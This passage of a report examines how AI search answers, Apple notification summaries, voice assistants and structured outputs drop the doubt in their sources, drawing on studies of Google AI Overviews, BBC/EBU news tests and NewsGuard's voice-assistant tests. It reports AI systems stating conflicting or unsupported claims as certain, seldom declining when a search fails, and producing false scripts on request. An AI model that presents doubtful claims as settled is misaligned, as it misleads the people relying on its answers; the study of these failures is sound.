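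Another option is to separate judging from writing. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models about research questions that nobody had yet answered. GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The figure rose to 95% when Zyskind built the answer from the model's own judgment and separate checks of the cited papers. Answering a research question is a different task from rewriting a sentence, but the gap resembles the one in the clinical notes, where a model could recognise most levels of doubt and still failed to write them down. If the same approach works for summaries, comparing the summary with its source in a separate step could restore more of the source's doubt than adding another instruction to the prompt.

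## How AI search answers handle doubt

An AI search engine also rewrites other people's text, but it draws on several pages at once and can return no answer. The most widely seen example is Google's AI Overviews, short summaries that appear above the ordinary results of some searches. Google says they reach more than 2 billion people, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). Google also offers AI Mode, a separate service that writes fuller answers and takes follow-up questions.

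### From the query to the answer

Suppose the boiler's owner asks Google how long the warranty lasts but doesn't name the model, so the question is ambiguous. The system then looks for relevant pages. AI Mode does this by "query fan-out", splitting the question into subtopics and searching for all of them at once. The search might return a manufacturer's page that gives two years, a shop's page that gives five, and a forum post by someone who thinks it was five. Or it might find nothing useful about this boiler. Google calls a subject with little good information on the web a "data void".

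A version of Google's Gemini model merges the pages into a short text. It can report that they disagree, or it can pick one figure. It can also drop "I think" from the forum post, as models often did with hedges in the rewriting experiments. The model itself may also be uncertain, with its probability split between two years and five. A short text has little room for any of this, and the median overview in Xu and colleagues' sample made 12 separate claims and cited eight pages. Below the text, Google adds a general notice that AI can make mistakes.

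A wrong search answer shows lost uncertainty only if there was an earlier sign of doubt, such as a hedged source, two sources that conflict, a search that found nothing, or answers that change when someone repeats the query. If every page gave two years and the overview gave five, the overview would be wrong, but no doubt would have been lost. Many reports of bad search answers don't include evidence of earlier doubt.

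### Google's confidence gates

Google decides for each search whether to show an AI overview. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), overviews should appear where they add something to the ordinary results and where the company has "high confidence in the quality of the responses".

AI Mode has a similar gate with a more visible effect. According to Google's help page, AI Mode sometimes gives a set of web links when there is "not high enough confidence in the quality or helpfulness" of an AI response. An advantage of this fallback is that the user can still read any hedges and disagreements in the pages, because no model has merged them into one answer.

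But this confidence covers helpfulness as well as accuracy, so a correct answer could fail the test for being of little use. Google's description doesn't include the score, the threshold or how often answers fail. The test is also pass or fail, so an answer that barely passes looks the same as one that passes easily, unless the model has put a hedge in the text. Google acknowledges that AI Mode may, in rare cases, "confidently present information that is inaccurate".

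AI Mode may also show a page of links for reasons other than doubt, such as when a query suggests that someone is at risk of self-harm or is looking for explicit content, or when an existing search feature would answer better. But people who open AI Mode have asked for an AI answer and usually get one, so a page of links there is probably a stronger sign of doubt than a missing overview is in ordinary search.

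Google also uses reinforcement learning to reward AI Mode's model for statements that are likely to be accurate and that its sources support. This could reduce errors by steering the model away from doubtful claims, but as Google describes it, the reward does not cover telling users how doubtful the remaining claims are.

### What a missing overview tells the user

Low confidence is only one of many reasons an AI overview may be missing. Google also tries to withhold overviews on highly sensitive or dangerous topics, in data voids, and where the ordinary results are good enough. They may not appear for breaking news. Some fail for technical reasons, and the page may then show a message such as "Can't generate an AI overview right now".

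Xu and colleagues measured how often overviews appear. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches from a fresh browser with no search history and found an overview on 13.7% of them. The wording of the search made a large difference:

| Type of search | Share with an overview |
|---|---|
| All searches | 13.7% |
| Questions | 64.7% |
| Searches not worded as questions | 9.5% |
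| Questions starting with "how" | 84.3% |
| Questions starting with "who" | 47.9% |
| Two words | 3.4% |
| Six words or more | 58.1% |
| Hobbies and leisure | 46.1% |
| Science | 39.9% |
| Health | 26.6% |
| Politics | 7.5% |

If these rates applied to searches about the boiler, the owner would rarely get an overview for "boiler warranty" but would usually get one for "how long does a boiler warranty last", even though the evidence about the warranty is the same. An owner who took the missing overview as a sign of doubt would mostly be reacting to the wording of the search.

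How often overviews appear also depends on the choice of queries. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found them on 57.8% of 11,000 queries, four times the rate Xu and colleagues found. Its queries were real information-seeking searches, balanced across 11 topics. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, of which more than half were about sport and few were worded as questions.

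There is also no good evidence that Google's selection of when to show overviews leaves only reliable answers. Xu and colleagues compared 19 topics and found no significant relation between how often overviews appeared and how well the cited pages supported them (r = 0.31, p = 0.19). A test with so few topics could easily miss a moderate effect, and it can't show what the withheld overviews would have looked like.

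### Tentative words in search answers

Huang and colleagues also compared the language of AI answers with and without search. They put their 11,000 queries to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, first without web access and then with a search tool, and collected Google's overviews for the same queries. They used a program that counts words from fixed lists to measure the share of tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and of words expressing certainty, such as "always" and "never".

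| System | Words per answer | Tentative words | Certain words | Ratio of certain to tentative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini with search | 140 | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.49 |
| Google AI Overviews | 83 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.49 |

The abstract describes this as a loss of hedging that preserves confident language, which is a little strong. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, but they declined less than tentative words, so the ratio of certain to tentative words rose.

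The first two rows are the more useful comparison because the model is the same in both. Multiplying the average share of tentative words by the average answer length gives roughly 2.2 tentative words per answer without search and 2.1 with it, so search does not seem to have removed many hedges. But the answers with search were 60% longer, and the additional text was mostly plain statement, so a reader might still find them more certain.

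The same calculation gives about 0.8 tentative words for Google's overviews, which is a real drop. But Google uses a different model, writes in a different style, and chooses which queries to answer. If that selection works, the overviews that appear should need fewer hedges than answers to every query would. The differences between topics fit this explanation. In technology, where only 32% of queries produced an overview, Google used 64% less tentative language than GPT-4o-mini with search. In education, history and business, where 74% to 84% of queries produced one, the two barely differed.

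Missing overviews may also have affected the averages directly. Huang and colleagues report 33,000 responses, or 11,000 for each system, although Google produced an overview for only slightly more than half of the queries. If they counted the missing overviews as empty text, this would have lowered Google's average share of tentative words, whatever the real overviews contained. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Google's average word length is too high for every missing overview to have counted as zero.

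The study did not check whether individual hedges in a source were kept in the answer. If an answer uses "is", word counts can't show whether the source used "may" or was just as definite. They also miss doubt expressed in other ways, such as a sentence that gives two dates and names the source of each.

### Hedged and conflicting sources

AI search answers can also lose doubt through the choice of source material. Huang and colleagues split the answers into single facts and used a language model to estimate how strongly passages from each cited page supported them. Pages with causal words such as "because" and words of certainty such as "definitely" supported more of the answer than other pages. Highly subjective pages supported less, by 2.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini with search and 3.2 for Google.

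They conclude that the systems prefer assertive prose. That may be right, but the measure would give a similar result if a system used a hedged page and dropped the hedge. "The warranty may last five years" only weakly supports "the warranty lasts five years", so the measure would count the hedged page as little used even if the claim came from it. Doubt is lost under either explanation, in the first when the system selects sources and in the second when it rewrites them.

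Xu and colleagues checked claims against the cited pages more directly. A language model sorted 98,020 claims from the overviews into five groups:

- Clear support, 84.6%
- Support only in broader or vaguer terms, 4.4%
- Conflicting evidence in the cited pages, 1.4%
- Contradicted by a cited page, 2.7%
- Not mentioned in the cited pages, 7.0%

They count the last three groups, 11.0% in total, as inconsistent with the sources. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 labels in a sample drawn equally from the five groups.

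Uncertainty was most likely lost in the claims with conflicting evidence. One overview gave 2024 as the year of *Good Grief*, Dan Levy's debut as a film director, although its cited pages dated the film to both 2023 and 2024. By contrast, an overview that described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon was plainly wrong, because according to its source the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

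The 1.4% figure doesn't measure how often doubt was lost, because the checker looked at isolated claims about the world and left out statements about the sources. If an overview had added that its sources disagreed, the count would not have shown it.

Some claims that count as consistent may also have lost doubt, because a fact-checking score can accept a claim that is more definite than its evidence. One overview stated that the 2026 Oscars were scheduled to end around 10:30 p.m. The cited pages gave no end time for that year. One mentioned 10:30 for the previous year's ceremony, and another gave the usual length as three and a half hours. An honest answer would have been "probably around 10:30", but the claim received the label for vague support and so counted as consistent.

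Citing more credible sources would probably not solve this on its own. In the same study, the credibility of the cited sites had almost no correlation (about 0.05) with how well they supported the claims.

### Doubt in answers about the news

News raises a different form of the problem, because a well-supported claim can be out of date within days. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested AI answers to news questions. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers to a common set of 30 questions and found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sources (31%) or accuracy (20%).

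Across all 3,113 questions, including local ones that some broadcasters added, the assistants refused to answer only 17 times (0.5%). The rate was 3% in an earlier round that the BBC ran alone. In the BBC's own figures, which are more closely comparable, refusals fell from 13 in the first round, 12 of them from Gemini, to one in the second.

BBC/EBU also cites a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which the share of questions chatbots left unanswered fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later. NewsGuard blames this for a rise in false information. In the BBC's results, however, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25% as refusals also fell. But the first BBC round used paid or business versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so this comparison is rough as well.

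A low refusal rate is not a fault in itself, because many of the questions had simple answers, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A companion toolkit by the BBC and EBU lists refusing legitimate questions and sounding overconfident as separate problems. A refusal rate for only the questions that nobody could yet answer would be more informative, but the study does not report one.

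The study also doesn't give a rate for overconfident tone. The journalists scored accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing and context. Overconfidence appears in their comments and examples, which are a mix of cases.

A BBC reviewer complained that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know". This is the clearest case of missing doubt, although the comment alone can't show whether the model had any internal sign of uncertainty. In a more complicated case, Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini's answer included a claim about the gesture's political meaning and cited Wikipedia. Wikipedia had attributed the claim to "some media outlets", but Gemini dropped that attribution, so readers could not tell whose view it was.

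Other examples were simply wrong answers. When a Finnish broadcaster asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it replied that they had not been and suggested that the user was thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. The tone made the error worse, but the example doesn't show that the system was uncertain at first and that this uncertainty was then lost.

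Outdated answers are harder to classify. In May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death in April. A simple check before publication could have caught the contradiction. Of the answers about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, 47% had significant problems other than sourcing, one of the highest rates in the test. Death tolls rise for days after an earthquake, so each article may have been right when it appeared. If a system merges the numbers without their dates, an early count looks final. Readers rely largely on the date to judge how uncertain a count is, and a summarizer could remove it while keeping every hedge. The published figures do not show how many of the bad answers had this fault.

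The broadcasters also asked for answers that used their own material where possible. This could have made the task harder when a broadcaster had little on the subject, so the error rates may not apply to ordinary questions.

### Searches that should have come back empty

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a 2025 Columbia Journalism Review study, tested eight AI search tools by giving them excerpts from news articles and asking for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. This task let the tools recognise failure more easily. According to Search Engine Land, the test used ten articles from each of 20 publishers, which made 200 queries per tool and 1,600 in all.

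Fortune (2025) reported that eight AI search tools were wrong more than 60% of the time overall. Government Technology gives error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, and reports that all eight consistently gave incorrect or speculative answers when they could have declined. According to MediaPost, they rarely used phrases such as "it's possible" or indicated that they couldn't find an article.

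ChatGPT hedged too rarely to flag most of its wrong answers. It was wrong on 134 of its 200 queries and, by Ulmer and colleagues' count, hedged in 7.5% of its responses, or about 15. Even if every hedge had been on a wrong answer, about 119 of the 134 wrong answers (89%) would have had none.

Wrong answers on this task are stronger evidence of missing doubt than most wrong answers, because a tool that can't find the excerpt on any page has good reason to say so. But the published results don't include what each search returned. Some tools may have found no match and named an article anyway, in which case the failed search was a reason for doubt that the answer didn't reflect. Others may have found a copy on another site and mistaken it for the original, and these tools might have had no reason to doubt their answers.

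These results are all from early 2025, and the products have changed since, so the results are better evidence of how the tools can fail than of how often they fail now.

### Accuracy and support in 2026

More recently, the New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews. The newspaper's article also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. Oumi analysed 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers. It found that 85% of the overviews were correct in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and 91% in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

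But the share of correct answers with some information that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Oumi found that only 39% of the Gemini 3 overviews were both correct and fully supported, and that 67% of individual claims had support.

The support figure is far below the 89% that Xu and colleagues found a month or two later. The two studies used different questions and counted different text as evidence. Oumi compared each overview with the short passages that Google's links highlighted, while Xu and colleagues used the whole page. A claim from elsewhere on the page would fail Oumi's test but could pass theirs. The 89% may itself be too low, since Xu and colleagues did not read social media or video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the inconsistent share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

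Google rejected Oumi's findings. A spokesperson told The Deep View (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026) that the analysis "uses one AI to grade another on an old benchmark" full of errors, and that the questions were unlike real searches. The last objection is fair, since few people search for such obscure facts. Oumi replied to the complaint about errors that Gemini models' scores differ by no more than about three percentage points between the original benchmark and a version Google had corrected. Oumi also checked samples of the automatic grades by hand, though the sample it describes contained only 25 overviews.

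The Times article also gave an estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. This estimate seems to apply the 9% error rate to all of Google's 5 trillion searches a year, which would give about 51 million wrong answers an hour. Many searches have no overview, so the real number is probably much lower.

None of these figures measures how often an answer drops the doubt in its sources. An unsupported claim may come from the model's memory and be true, and a supported one may have had its hedge removed. Individual cases in the article are more useful for that. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the right year was 1986. One of the three pages it cited, from Wikipedia, gave both years, and the other two did not settle which was right. The overview therefore turned conflicting evidence into one definite date. Another error involved no lost doubt, because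 the source was clear. Asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google answered that there was no record of it, even though it linked to the organisation's own list, which included him.

Google's overviews can also change when the same query is repeated, even seconds apart, and one version may be right and the other wrong. Researchers use this kind of variation to estimate a model's internal confidence, but the person searching sees only one answer. Google's help page for AI Mode advises users to ask "multiple versions of your question", which amounts to sampling the system by hand. This is a reasonable check, but Google points out that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may produce different answers because each question leans one way.

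### Disclaimers and health answers

Google prints a general warning below its AI answers. In the Miami Herald article, the warning is in fine print and reads "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses". The Decoder's *Google's AI overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives a slightly different wording.

The warning is true and may remind some people to check, but it appears under every answer, so it can't help anyone decide which ones to check. A system that gives every answer 60% confidence has the same weakness, though it at least provides a number. Users may also miss a caveat near the end of a long overview, because Google shortens long overviews until the user clicks "Show more".

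The cited links are a better safeguard in principle, since they lead back to any doubts the sources expressed, but few people follow them. In a 2025 Pew Research Center study that Huang and colleagues cite, people clicked a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits.

For health, money and similar subjects, Google requires stronger sources, and many overviews advise people to consult an expert or verify the information. This advice is more specific than the general notice, but it depends on the topic rather than on how doubtful the particular answer is. Health claims were the best supported of any topic in Xu and colleagues' study, at 94.8%, though the study included only 74 health overviews.

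Support of this kind did not prevent serious mistakes. In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation into misleading health overviews, including one in which Google advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) reports that specialists considered this the opposite of standard advice and potentially fatal. The main fault was that the advice was wrong, though a hedge would have made it slightly less dangerous.

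The overviews about liver tests are closer to a case of lost uncertainty. People had asked for the normal range, which can depend on the laboratory and the patient. An overview that gives one set of numbers without this qualification can reassure someone whose result needs attention, even if the numbers are right for other people.

According to Search Engine Journal, Google replied that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots, and that the overviews included links to reputable sources and recommendations to seek expert advice. Google also said the vast majority of overviews were factual and helpful. But advising patients to see a doctor is different from warning them that the numbers above that advice may not apply.

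Google then removed the overviews for two of the searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests, according to Gizmodo (2026). This stops the bad answers from appearing, but removal alone does not tell people who already saw them that anything was wrong. Someone searching for the first time cannot tell whether Google withdrew an overview or never had a reason to show one.

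## Notifications and spoken answers

Notifications and spoken answers probably leave less room for a caveat than any other common use of a language model. A search answer appears on a page with links that the user can open, but a notification on a locked phone has only a line or two, and a smart speaker has no page.

### Summaries of summaries

Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features for newer iPhones, iPads and Macs. One feature groups several notifications from the same app into a one-sentence summary, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News*.

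When a model summarizes a news alert, it is working from an editor's short summary of the article. It has no access to the article itself, as heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* points out, so it can't restore a qualification that the editor left out. If the word "may" is the only sign of uncertainty in the alert, a summary that drops it will present the claim as certain.

Grouping alerts into one summary adds another difficulty. TidBITS's *When Are Summaries Valuable* (2025) criticizes summaries that combine unrelated stories, or information that has changed several times since the first alert. If two alerts give different death tolls, one might be an early count and the other a later one, but a one-line summary has little room to say when each was reported.

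In June 2024, before the launch, Apple (2024) acknowledged in a description of its models that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance". The company tested 750 summaries for each use, such as emails or notifications, and included both single and stacked items. Graders scored each summary on five dimensions, and one poor score made the whole summary "poor". This rating doesn't separate lost nuance from other faults, so it can't show how often summaries dropped words like "may".

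### Invented facts and lost qualifications

In December 2024 the BBC complained to Apple about a summary of three BBC news alerts. The summary began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The other two parts of the summary, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. Nothing in the BBC's account suggests that any story had raised the possibility that Mangione had shot himself, so the error was an invented claim rather than a loss of uncertainty expressed in the source.

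An earlier summary of New York Times alerts, from 21 November, is a better example of a lost qualification. It included the words "Netanyahu arrested", but the article had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. The summary presented a possible arrest as fact, much as models turned possible diagnoses into definite ones in the clinical notes. The original probably contained no word such as "may", so a check for missing hedges would not have caught the change. A journalist posted a screenshot of the summary online, but the BBC could not independently verify it.

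heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* mentions two more false BBC alerts, about a darts world champion and a tennis player who had supposedly come out. The tennis alert looks like another invented fact. The darts alert is harder to classify. If the original reported a win in an earlier round, the summary turned a possible title into an actual one.

A few screenshots can't show how often this happens, but AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's model on a much larger scale. The non-profit reached the model through Apple's tools for app developers, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, so the test did not involve live notifications.

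One part of the test used 70,000 workplace scenarios with an ambiguous pronoun. In an invented example, "The surgeon phoned the nurse because she was late", either person could be the one who was late. In 77% of cases, the summary linked the pronoun to one profession, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. In making these choices, the model removed the uncertainty without deleting a hedge, because the ambiguous pronoun was the only sign of doubt.

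In another 900 ambiguous social scenarios, the model invented an association 15% of the time. Google's Gemma3-1B, which is about a third of the size, did so in 6% of cases, so small size doesn't fully explain the errors of Apple's model. But AI Forensics wrote these texts to be ambiguous, and the error rate is probably much lower for real notifications, most of which aren't ambiguous.

### What a label can tell the reader

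Apple first responded to the BBC by pointing out that the summaries were optional and that it was improving them with users' feedback. In January 2025, with iOS 18.3, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps. Summaries for other apps continued, but now appeared in italics to distinguish them from ordinary notifications. Apple also added a warning in the settings that the feature was still in testing and could make errors.

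News summaries returned in a beta of iOS 26 in mid-2025 and reached all users with the full release that September. Users now had to choose whether to turn them on. Miller's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* reports that the choice came with a bright red warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* notes that no other app category had such a warning. Each news summary was also labeled "Summarized by Apple Intelligence".

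These labels do show the reader who wrote the words. A large part of the BBC's complaint was that the claim about Mangione had appeared under its name. The line of text is clearer than the italics, which help only readers who know what the italics mean.

But a label on every summary, like the general notice under Google's search answers, doesn't show which ones are wrong. The three-part summary about Mangione would have been entirely in italics, the false part as well as the two accurate ones. If, say, one summary in 200 is seriously wrong, a reader who knows this should give each summary a 0.5% chance of being seriously wrong, and seeing the label again doesn't change that figure.

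The red warning also appears when someone turns the feature on, which may be months before they read a false headline. Users who follow its advice have to open the original alerts, which takes away most of the time the feature saves. TidBITS puts that saving at a few seconds at best. heise online doubts that many users of AI systems check the output at all.

### The feature since its return

Early results from the test version were odd but mostly harmless. It condensed five items from Apple's news app into "Cannabis smells everywhere; Ozzy Osbourne's influence on heavy metal; smell and age intelligence". heise online considered each part true but the whole almost meaningless.

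A month after the release, 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* found no reports of new controversies. Its writer used to see about one inaccurate summary a week and could not recall any since the feature's return. TechRadar's *I’ve disabled this iOS 26 Apple Intelligence feature* disagreed, and its reviewer turned the summaries off, judging that they still weren't ready. Both are personal impressions, which are more likely to pick up absurd summaries than subtle errors, since a reader who never opens the original can't notice that "may" has become "will".

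The feature is still available in late 2026. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 describes it as a way to condense "long or stacked notifications", and users can choose which apps it covers. The guide's setup instructions don't include a warning about accuracy, though the phone may still show one. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple Intelligence has 20+ brand new features in iOS 27*, reports that many of the new features use a new generation of Apple Intelligence. If the summaries use it too, the error rates that AI Forensics found may no longer apply.

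### From text to voice

A typical voice assistant converts the user's question to text, and a language model writes a reply. The system then shortens the reply or rewrites it for listening, and a speech synthesizer reads the result aloud. Developers can control delivery with Speech Synthesis Markup Language (SSML), a set of tags that specify speed, pitch, volume and pauses. Some newer assistants generate the audio without a separate script.

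Suppose the boiler's owner uses a phone to ask about the warranty. The screen could show "probably two years" with a link to the manual, the five-year figure on a second line, and a footnote that the manual is ambiguous. A loudspeaker can't display a link or a footnote. It could read out the second figure and the remark about the manual, but each would take a few more seconds, so a designer who wants short answers has a reason to cut them. The remaining words, or the way they are spoken, would then have to convey the doubt.

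Voice assistants can also read formatting aloud as the wrong words. *Alexa+, the Liar?*, Notebookcheck's review of Amazon's new AI assistant, describes how the assistant read the dash before each ingredient in a recipe as "minus", as in "minus 500 grams of potatoes". Listeners can easily correct that mistake, but if an assistant misread the dash in a range such as "2-5 years", they might not realise that there had been a range.

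A listener also can't glance back at an earlier sentence. In earlier research, people remembered more of a short paragraph when they heard it but more of a long passage when they read it, which suggests that this matters more for long answers. A brief spoken answer with one hedge may therefore work about as well as a written one, while a caveat in the middle of a long spoken answer is easier to miss.

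### Pitch, pace and pauses

Unlike text, speech can also convey doubt through the sound of the voice. Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) review earlier research in *From Delays to Densities* and report that confident speakers talk faster and louder, with fewer and shorter pauses, and that their pitch tends to fall at the end of an utterance. Doubtful speakers more often let it rise, as in a question. Listeners use most of these cues to judge a speaker's confidence, and they also respond to them in synthetic voices. Average pitch is a less reliable cue, since some studies link confidence with a lower voice and others with a higher one.

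*Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) also lists slow responses and unsteady loudness as signs of doubt. It warns against simply counting fillers such as "um", because counts don't capture gradual differences in doubt and automatic transcripts may record fillers unreliably.

A voice assistant that slows down or pauses to signal doubt could easily be misunderstood. Slowing down on a number can make it sound important instead of doubtful, since people also slow down for emphasis. A pause before the answer may come from slow hardware, and Notebookcheck's reviewer found Alexa+ noticeably slower to respond than the old Alexa on older devices.

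Even if an assistant said "um" only when it was unsure, people might just find it more natural. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of voices in phone scams, listeners took "um", pauses and stutters as signs that the speaker was human. Most listeners labelled six of the eight AI clips as human and five of the eight human clips as AI.

### Deciding whether to salt the roads

Stokes and colleagues tested whether spoken doubt changes what people do. Their participants ran an imaginary road maintenance company with a budget of $12,000 and decided on each of 12 nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, the company lost $3,000. Salting was therefore the better choice, on average, when the chance of freezing was above one third. Participants earned a small bonus for the money they had left.

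Each person got the forecasts as speech, as text or as a chart. The spoken and written forecasts gave the most likely low temperature, a range with a 50% chance of containing it, and the full range of possible lows. Some versions were plain, and others added hedges such as "might" and "could". The spoken versions with hedges also had a short pause before each number, a slightly lower pitch, and numbers and hedges slowed to about two thirds of normal speed.

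In the first experiment, with 109 people, participants more often left roads unsalted when they should have salted them if the forecast was spoken rather than shown in a chart. Yet they trusted the spoken forecasts most, rating them 9% to 17% higher than text for clarity, accuracy and usefulness. The added signs of doubt had no measurable effect on decisions, confidence or trust.

The researchers then tested five degrees of doubt in each format, with 396 people. The most doubtful spoken version combined the hedges, pauses and slower pace with the rising pitch of a question. Listeners in a small pilot study had found this rise the clearest sign of uncertainty, but it made no significant difference to the decisions of people who heard the forecasts. With all three formats pooled, the hedged or less precise forecasts did lead to slightly more cautious decisions than the plain ones. Speech no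 longer led to riskier decisions than the other formats.

A later experiment, *Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024), involved 218 people and six synthetic voices. It comes close to directly comparing one answer in text and in voice, because readers and listeners got the same hedged wording, along with a chart whose temperature scale had been removed.

| Experiment | People | Risky decisions | Confidence in own decision | Trust in the forecast |
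|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice, two degrees of doubt | 109 | More with speech than with charts | Lower with text than with charts | Highest for speech |
| One voice, five degrees of doubt | 396 | No clear difference | Lower with text than with speech | Higher for speech than for charts |
| Six voices | 218 | More with speech than with charts | Lower with text than with speech | No clear difference |

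In the six-voice experiment, speech made people more likely both to skip salting when it was needed and to salt when it wasn't. On average, the temperature at which they switched between salting and not salting was no worse than with text or charts. They seem to have lost track of the numbers rather than become bolder. The spoken forecast lasted about 30 seconds, most people played it only once, and only 12 wrote anything down.

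The listeners were nonetheless a little more confident than the readers, averaging 85.5 against 82.4 on a scale from 50 to 100. The spoken version had all the hedges of the written one, plus pauses and slower delivery, but these extra signs of doubt did not make people more cautious about their choices. The experiment can't show whether speech raised confidence or text lowered it. Confidence was slightly higher with higher-pitched voices, but no feature of the voices affected the quality of decisions.

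These results don't transfer easily to voice assistants. The forecasts gave explicit odds, while an assistant usually says "probably" without giving any. They were also about the weather, which is uncertain for everybody, and people may react differently to an assistant that is unsure of its own facts. The researchers tested only realistic changes in the voice, so stronger ones might have had more effect.

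Adding a screen may help a voice assistant convey uncertainty. In *Mixing Modes* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024), 20 people tried two prototypes that combined a spoken forecast with text and charts. Depending on the prototype, 15 to 17 of them used the charts to decide. Many liked the narration, but mainly as support, and some found the combination overwhelming. The study was too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that an assistant with a display should also show the uncertainty on screen.

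### Voice assistants in use

Google's help page for an early preview of AI answers on its home speakers, before the current Gemini for Home, describes a chime that played before each AI answer. Like Apple's label, the chime indicated where the answer came from but not how reliable it was. The advice to double-check answers was on the help page, so someone listening to the speaker would not hear it.

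Alexa used to decline many questions with "Sorry, I don't know that one". This was a crude form of abstention, since the system may have failed to understand the question. Notebookcheck reported in June 2026 that the reply seemed to have disappeared with Alexa+, which instead asks for clarification when a request is unclear. That is an improvement for ambiguous requests, but it doesn't help with uncertainty about the facts.

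When the reviewer asked Alexa+ about the depth of Lake Neufeld in Austria, it described "a very shallow lake" only a few metres deep. The lake is 24 metres deep, and the assistant had probably confused it with the shallower Lake Neusiedl. The Alexa app answered correctly every time the reviewer typed the question. Using voice may not have caused the error, though, because AI answers can vary from one attempt to the next, as Google's overviews do.

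NewsGuard, the company that rates news sites, has tested voice assistants more systematically, though for false claims rather than hedging. In *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), it put 20 false claims to ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Alexa+. For each claim, the testers asked whether it was true, then asked a leading question that assumed it was, and finally requested a script that presented it as fact. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* gives the share of answers that repeated the claim:

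| Prompt | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Leading question | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Request for a false script | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| All prompts | 22% | 23% | 0% |

The high rates come from the scripts, where the assistant has been told to present something false. They show weak protection against misuse, which is a different problem from lost doubt. On the neutral questions, which are more relevant here, ChatGPT and Gemini each repeated one claim out of 20. A difference this small from Alexa+ could easily be chance.

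The scoring had three outcomes: debunking the claim, avoiding the question, or repeating the claim. It had no separate category for an answer that expressed doubt, such as "I'm not sure that's true." Hedges also appeared in some of the false scripts. In one about a US immigration agent, Gemini announced that investigations had "reportedly uncovered" a false detail. The word "reportedly" sounds like a newsreader's habit and gives the listener little reason to doubt the claim.

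Amazon told NewsGuard that Alexa+ draws on the Associated Press, Reuters and other news organisations, including more than 200 local newspapers. Blachez and colleagues give this access as a reason for its perfect score. That is plausible, but the test did not separate the effects of the sources and Amazon's other safeguards. Alexa+ may also refuse requests for a script more readily.

The results can't show whether voice is worse than text either. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, a higher rate than any of the voice assistants. But that test used ten different claims and a wider range of products, some of them probably weaker than the three voice assistants.

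## Data fields that leave no room for "I don't know"

Search answers, notifications and speech reach a person, who may notice an odd phrase, but much of what language models write goes to other programs. A company may use a model to copy invoices into an accounting database, or to sort support calls by the customer's mood. The receiving program has a fixed field for each item, so a remark such as "the manual is ambiguous" is lost unless there is a field for it.

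### Forms that programs can read

Many of these products use JSON, a text format that pairs names with values, as in `warranty_years: 2`. A JSON schema lists the fields the model has to fill in and gives each one a type, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list. A required field must appear in the output. A schema can also limit a field to a closed list of values, such as "positive", "negative" and "mixed". Unless that list includes a value such as "unknown", a required field always holds an ordinary answer.

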